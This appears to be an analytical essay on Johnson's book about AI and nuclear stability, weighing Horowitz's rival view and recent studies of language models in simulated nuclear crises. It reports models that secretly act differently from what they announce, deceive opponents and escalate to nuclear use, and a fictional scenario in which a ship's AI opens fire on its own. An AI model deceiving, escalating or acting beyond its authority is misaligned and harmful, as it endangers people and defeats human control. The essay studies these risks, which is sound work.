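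Johnson argues that the division between tactical uses of AI, such as finding targets in a battle, and strategic decisions about nuclear weapons is "not a binary one", so limiting AI to tactical uses may not be safe. A program that sorts satellite images for a field commander also influences what the commander reports, and those reports help national leaders decide whether a rival is preparing for nuclear war. The program's advice may also lead to a strike like the one on the command post in the invented Taiwan crisis, even if no one used AI to make a strategic decision.

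The strongest historical support for this argument is VRYAN, a Soviet computer program meant to warn leaders of an American first strike. According to Johnson, its input data were often biased, and its results increased the Kremlin's fear that the United States was seeking the ability to strike first. VRYAN had no authority to launch anything, so the case shows that a machine can make leaders more afraid just by giving them information, though it doesn't show how much the program added to fears they already had.

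One argument for these systems is that human judgement is also poor under pressure. Johnson agrees that AI might reduce errors caused by fatigue, catch false alarms and give leaders more time to think. He mentions RAID, an American military program that tries to predict an enemy's movements up to five hours ahead. In early tests it was faster and more accurate than human planners, but those tests concerned ground combat, where there are many more examples to learn from than in nuclear war. Johnson also fears that confidence in such predictions could tempt a government to take risks that uncertainty would have discouraged.

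Johnson (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, repeats the warning about opaque advice and shrinking decision time. In one of its fictional scenarios, a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an unmanned Chinese vessel, software on both sides classifies routine movements as threats, and a limited nuclear exchange follows within 48 hours. But Taiwan's systems also deploy missile batteries automatically, and in a second scenario an American ship's AI opens fire by itself. Both scenarios therefore combine the danger of bad advice with the more familiar danger of letting machines act.

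American nuclear policy allows for the kind of software that concerns Johnson. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review proposed using technologies such as machine learning to support faster and better strategic decisions. The 2022 review promised "advanced" decision support for nuclear command, which Johnson takes to include AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) argues that modernising this command system requires urgent attention to governance and the ethical use of emerging technologies, as well as technical upgrades.

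## How reviewers received the book and where other analysts disagree

At least five academic journals reviewed Johnson's book. Cladi's *Review of James Johnson, Artificial intelligence and the future of warfare* (2021) appeared in *Defence Studies* two months after the book. Reinhold and Reuter's *Johnson, J. (2021). Artificial Intelligence and The Future of Warfare* (2022), published in the German journal *Zeitschrift für Außen- und Sicherheitspolitik*, presented the book as an attempt to separate proven military uses of AI from speculation. They reported Johnson's complaint that hype makes it easy to overstate both the opportunities and the dangers, and quoted his view that talk of superintelligent machines threatening humanity had nothing to do with AI's actual capabilities.

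Manchester University Press quotes four reviews on its page for Johnson's book. Publishers choose such quotes to sell copies, so the reviewers may also have had objections that the page leaves out. Augusto Dall'Agnol, in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, praised the book for giving non-technical readers a clear grounding in the technology. Reuben Steff, in *Defense & Security Analysis*, called it a must-read for scholars, decision-makers and military leaders. Reinhold and Reuter thought it gave a good and comprehensive view of nuclear politics and new technology.

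Mark Grzegorzewski, reviewing the book in *Intelligence and National Security*, thought it stood out from similar books because it examines how AI affects the collection and analysis of intelligence, and therefore what a state perceives and does. That part of the book has aged well, better than the technical primer that Dall'Agnol liked.

The publisher's page also includes praise from Rose Gottemoeller of Stanford University and Mick Ryan, an Australian major general, but doesn't attribute it to any journal. These look like endorsements gathered before publication, and the University of Aberdeen's announcement of the book, *Dr James Johnson publishes new book*, already quoted Ryan.

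### Horowitz's case for military caution

Horowitz, who worked on emerging military capabilities at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, offers the most developed alternative to Johnson's view. In a 2026 article that does not discuss the book, he addresses the same question and reaches a less alarming conclusion.

Horowitz thinks a state's willingness to take risks with AI depends mainly on its confidence in its second-strike capability. A program that could order retaliation by itself is most useful to a government that expects an attack to kill its leaders before they can act. A government whose submarines would survive an attack gains little from such a program but takes on the full risk of a malfunction, so it should leave the decision to people. Horowitz suggests that this may be why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in the core of their nuclear systems.

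He adds that armed forces want their weapons to work and that leaders dislike limiting their own options. Many predictions of disaster assume that a military would automate early warning, and he asks why it would want to. Johnson concedes that commanders have these preferences, but expects competition to overcome them.

Horowitz also expects trust in AI to change with experience. When a technology is new, people may trust it too much. In experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. Those with the aid missed events it had not flagged, and followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other, fully reliable instruments.

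Disappointment can then produce a "trust gap", in which people trust the technology less than its performance warrants. In the American Civil War, for example, Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles although better breech-loaders were available. A trust gap could also be dangerous in nuclear warning, if officers ignored a program that had correctly identified a false alarm. Horowitz expects that as people gain experience with the technology, their trust will come to match how well it works.

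Nuclear warning does not give crews the kind of experience they need to calibrate their trust in software. A driver learns that navigation software is wrong by arriving at the wrong place. Warning crews can learn how often a program raises false alarms, but not how often it would miss a real attack, because there have been none. Each new version may also behave differently from the one they had learned to judge. Calibrated trust is easier to imagine for software that finds tanks, where crews soon learn whether it was right.

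Horowitz agrees with Johnson that conventional uses of AI could threaten strategic stability even if every state kept its nuclear systems as safe as possible. He also agrees that entanglement could put nuclear forces at risk in a purely conventional conflict, which is the main danger in Johnson's chapter on the United States and China. They disagree more about whether AI is inherently destabilizing and how many states will rush to put it near their nuclear weapons.

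### AI or vulnerable arsenals as the source of danger

If Horowitz is right, a vulnerable arsenal leads to dangerous automation. The Soviet Perimeter system offers some support for this view, because it shows that the Soviet Union was evidently tempted to automate retaliation long before machine learning. By most accounts, Perimeter would check for a response from the General Staff after detecting a nuclear attack. If none came, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order to strike the United States. Experts still disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

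Russia today has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, yet in 2018 President Vladimir Putin described an uncrewed underwater vehicle, later named Poseidon, that would carry a nuclear weapon. Horowitz argues that Russia sees its conventional forces as inferior to America's and so relies more on nuclear ones. That is plausible, but it means that a secure arsenal may not be enough to make a state cautious.

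China's nuclear arsenal has grown a great deal since Johnson began writing about it. The US Defense Department estimated that China had a number of warheads in the low 200s in 2020 and more than 600 by mid-2024, and expected it to have over 1,000 by 2030. If China had 300 launchers instead of 100, the average number of survivors in the earlier 0.90 example would rise from 10 to 30. Horowitz's theory implies that this growth should make Beijing less willing to take risks with AI.

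The same growth worries Washington. Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), a review of a later book by Johnson, notes that the head of US Strategic Command said in 2022 that his staff were "furiously" rewriting deterrence theory because they now had to deter both Russia and China, which was becoming a near-equal nuclear competitor. Beijing may therefore gain confidence while Washington loses some.

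Horowitz's own theory gives another reason for doubt about China. Autocratic governments often distrust their soldiers, and software cannot refuse an order out of hidden opposition to the regime. He thinks this could make such governments more willing to accept dangerous uses of AI, and that Leninist states such as China are especially likely to want central control. China's political system could therefore encourage dangerous uses of AI even if its larger arsenal discourages them.

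Horowitz starts from how confident a state is in its second-strike capability independently of AI, whereas Johnson argues that AI, or exaggerated belief in its capabilities, can destroy that confidence. If Johnson is right, Horowitz's theory predicts that frightened states will then automate more. The evidence better supports the view that vulnerability is the underlying problem and AI can make it worse. This view is closer to Horowitz's than to the claim that AI is destabilizing in itself, but it preserves much of Johnson's concern.

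### Competition and military caution

The public record gives Horowitz some support on American caution. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Defense Department promised to keep a person involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. While the B-21 bomber was in development, the general who led the Air Force's nuclear forces said he wanted a crew on board, especially because the aircraft would carry nuclear weapons. According to Arms Control Today, Congress also ordered a "failsafe review" to look for better safeguards against mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use, including use caused by a false warning.

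Militaries also face competitive pressure to use AI. The US National Security Commission on AI warned that defending against AI-equipped opponents without using AI would be "an invitation to disaster". In October 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the agency that maintains American nuclear warheads, said AI would inevitably be used for things that touch nuclear weapons.

These statements conflict less than they seem to, because the caution is strongest where a machine might launch or carry a nuclear weapon, while the pressure is strongest in conventional warfare and in the systems that supply information. A military could therefore be careful with its nuclear weapons and still help cause the kind of crisis Johnson describes. But statements by American officials are poor evidence of what China, Russia or Pakistan will do.

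Horowitz thinks the danger also depends on the speed of technical progress. Very slow progress would leave militaries unwilling to deploy AI, while very fast progress might soon make it reliable enough to use safely. The danger is greatest in between, when AI is impressive enough to deploy but still has serious safety problems. Recent experiments suggest that language models may be at that stage, at least as advisers in a nuclear crisis.

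### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Johnson fears that faster warfare will leave people formally in charge but without time to think. Horowitz sees a related danger, that a government afraid of losing a conventional war very quickly might adopt launch on warning or delegate nuclear authority in advance. But he points out that nuclear planners already allow for sudden conventional defeat, and that faster analysis of a missile warning could give leaders more time. Whether the extra speed helps would depend largely on the quality of the analysis.

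In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention, and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose choice was replaced knew.

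| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when it was losing. All-out war was much rarer, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times through simulated accidents, although it had already chosen extreme actions.

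GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. This resembles the pressure to use weapons or lose them, but it is weaker evidence about machine speed, because the deadlines limited the number of turns before a model lost, not the time it had to respond. The deadlines also belonged to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of the story.

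Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, which gives a different impression. They asked eight models multiple-choice questions about 151 invented situations, 76 of them crises in which a nuclear-armed state had to decide how far to escalate. They varied the country and some of the wording and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crises, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

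Part of the gap between 95% and 2% arises because the first figure counts whole games and the second counts single answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, with two players choosing each turn, so a typical game contained about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. That is half of what Payne found, so the setting probably matters too. His models remembered earlier bluffs, could lose the game and faced an opponent that kept pushing, while a model answering a single question has no defeat to avoid. The two studies also used mostly different models.

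Both found that models readily make nuclear threats. In Payne's games, opponents more often responded to threats by escalating than by complying. If real governments reacted the same way, a model could give dangerous advice without ever recommending a nuclear strike.

Jensen and colleagues' most useful finding for Johnson's argument about advisers may be how often the models contradicted themselves. When asked each escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time to only 43% of the questions. For 24% of them, it chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something milder in others. An officer who asked once would see a confident recommendation and no sign that the next might be different. On average, the models also chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though some differences between countries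 may reflect their real policies.

It is unclear whether people would do better. Lamparth and colleagues found in 2024 that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a US–China wargame, but that game had no nuclear options. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) reports that few studies systematically compare models with human decision-makers in realistic simulations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that nobody yet has a way to verify that a model would avoid catastrophic escalation in military use.

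In the games and the benchmark, the models made the choices and no president or general had to decide whether to accept them, so the results cannot show that human control fails. They show that the advice may be erratic, and the experiments on automated aids give some reason to expect that people would rely on it too much. Johnson's worry about advisory software has better support now than in 2021, although nobody knows how often a leader would follow such advice in a real crisis.

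### The book's premises and Johnson's later work

Payne's experiment would have made little sense with the narrow, brittle AI that Johnson described in 2021. The models played through seven kinds of crisis, assessing their opponents and sometimes deceiving them. AI is no longer limited to tightly defined problems.

AI is still unreliable, but its mistakes can be less obvious than confusing a toothbrush with a baseball bat. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a real strike, but still predicted restraint and lost to a nuclear attack on that turn. A busy reader might find its reasoning persuasive.

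Johnson's other technical premise, that general AI was at least several decades away, also looks much more doubtful now. Horowitz cites a 2017 survey in which AI researchers expected, on average, that AI would need about 45 years to be able to do mathematical research, but it was doing so by 2026. Because the book covers only narrow AI, it leaves out the systems that governments now have most reason to ask about, including models that can read intelligence reports, propose military options and write software. If military planners use one model for all of these tasks, the same flaw could affect several of them at once.

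Johnson's position has also changed. In *AI and the Bomb* (2023), he centred a new account of nuclear risk on inadvertent escalation and described an "AI security dilemma" with three causes. Sudden breakthroughs give states a reason to move first, civilian technology such as commercial satellites may have hidden military uses, and private companies develop much of the technology for reasons that governments do not control. The last two are useful additions to the 2021 book, which concentrates on what states do. But Johnson also used "AI" to cover related technologies, including cyberspace, GPS and 3D printing, which makes it harder to tell how much of the danger comes from AI itself.

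Johnson also gave more attention to catalytic war, which is war between two states set off by a third party. His Modern War Institute article, *Artificial intelligence, autonomy and the risk of catalytic nuclear war*, opens with a real case from 2016. A website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack, and Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that his country had nuclear weapons too. Israel's defence ministry soon exposed the report as false. The case shows that a crude fake can reach a senior official, but it involved no AI and did not come close to war.

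By the time of *The AI Commander* (2024), Johnson expected AI to become a strategic actor, not just a neutral force multiplier, according to the University of Aberdeen's *Dr James Johnson announces new book "The AI Commander"*. This departs considerably from his 2021 book.

In his April 2025 policy note, Johnson connected AI with the stability–instability paradox, the idea that nuclear weapons prevent large wars but make smaller ones seem safe enough to fight. He argued that AI makes these smaller conflicts more dangerous because they can escalate before people understand what is happening. The note describes two wars over Taiwan, which he acknowledges are fictional. *AI and the Bomb* also opens with a fictional "flash war", set in June 2025, that kills millions within two hours. Such stories can help officials notice weaknesses in their plans, but they are not evidence that events would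 go that way, because the author decides how every machine and general behaves.

A footnote in the note cites somewhat better evidence from a Taiwan wargame that CNAS ran in 2022. The organisers found that inadvertent escalation could quickly get out of control, and they thought China might use a nuclear weapon as a demonstration despite its no-first-use pledge. These findings support Johnson's general account but do not isolate any effect of AI.

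Johnson's proposals had become more specific by then. He wanted tests designed to deceive military AI systems, joint exercises involving them, and a rule that several people must confirm any high-stakes action. That rule would help if one officer trusted a program too much, but less so if everyone confirming the action relied on the same program.
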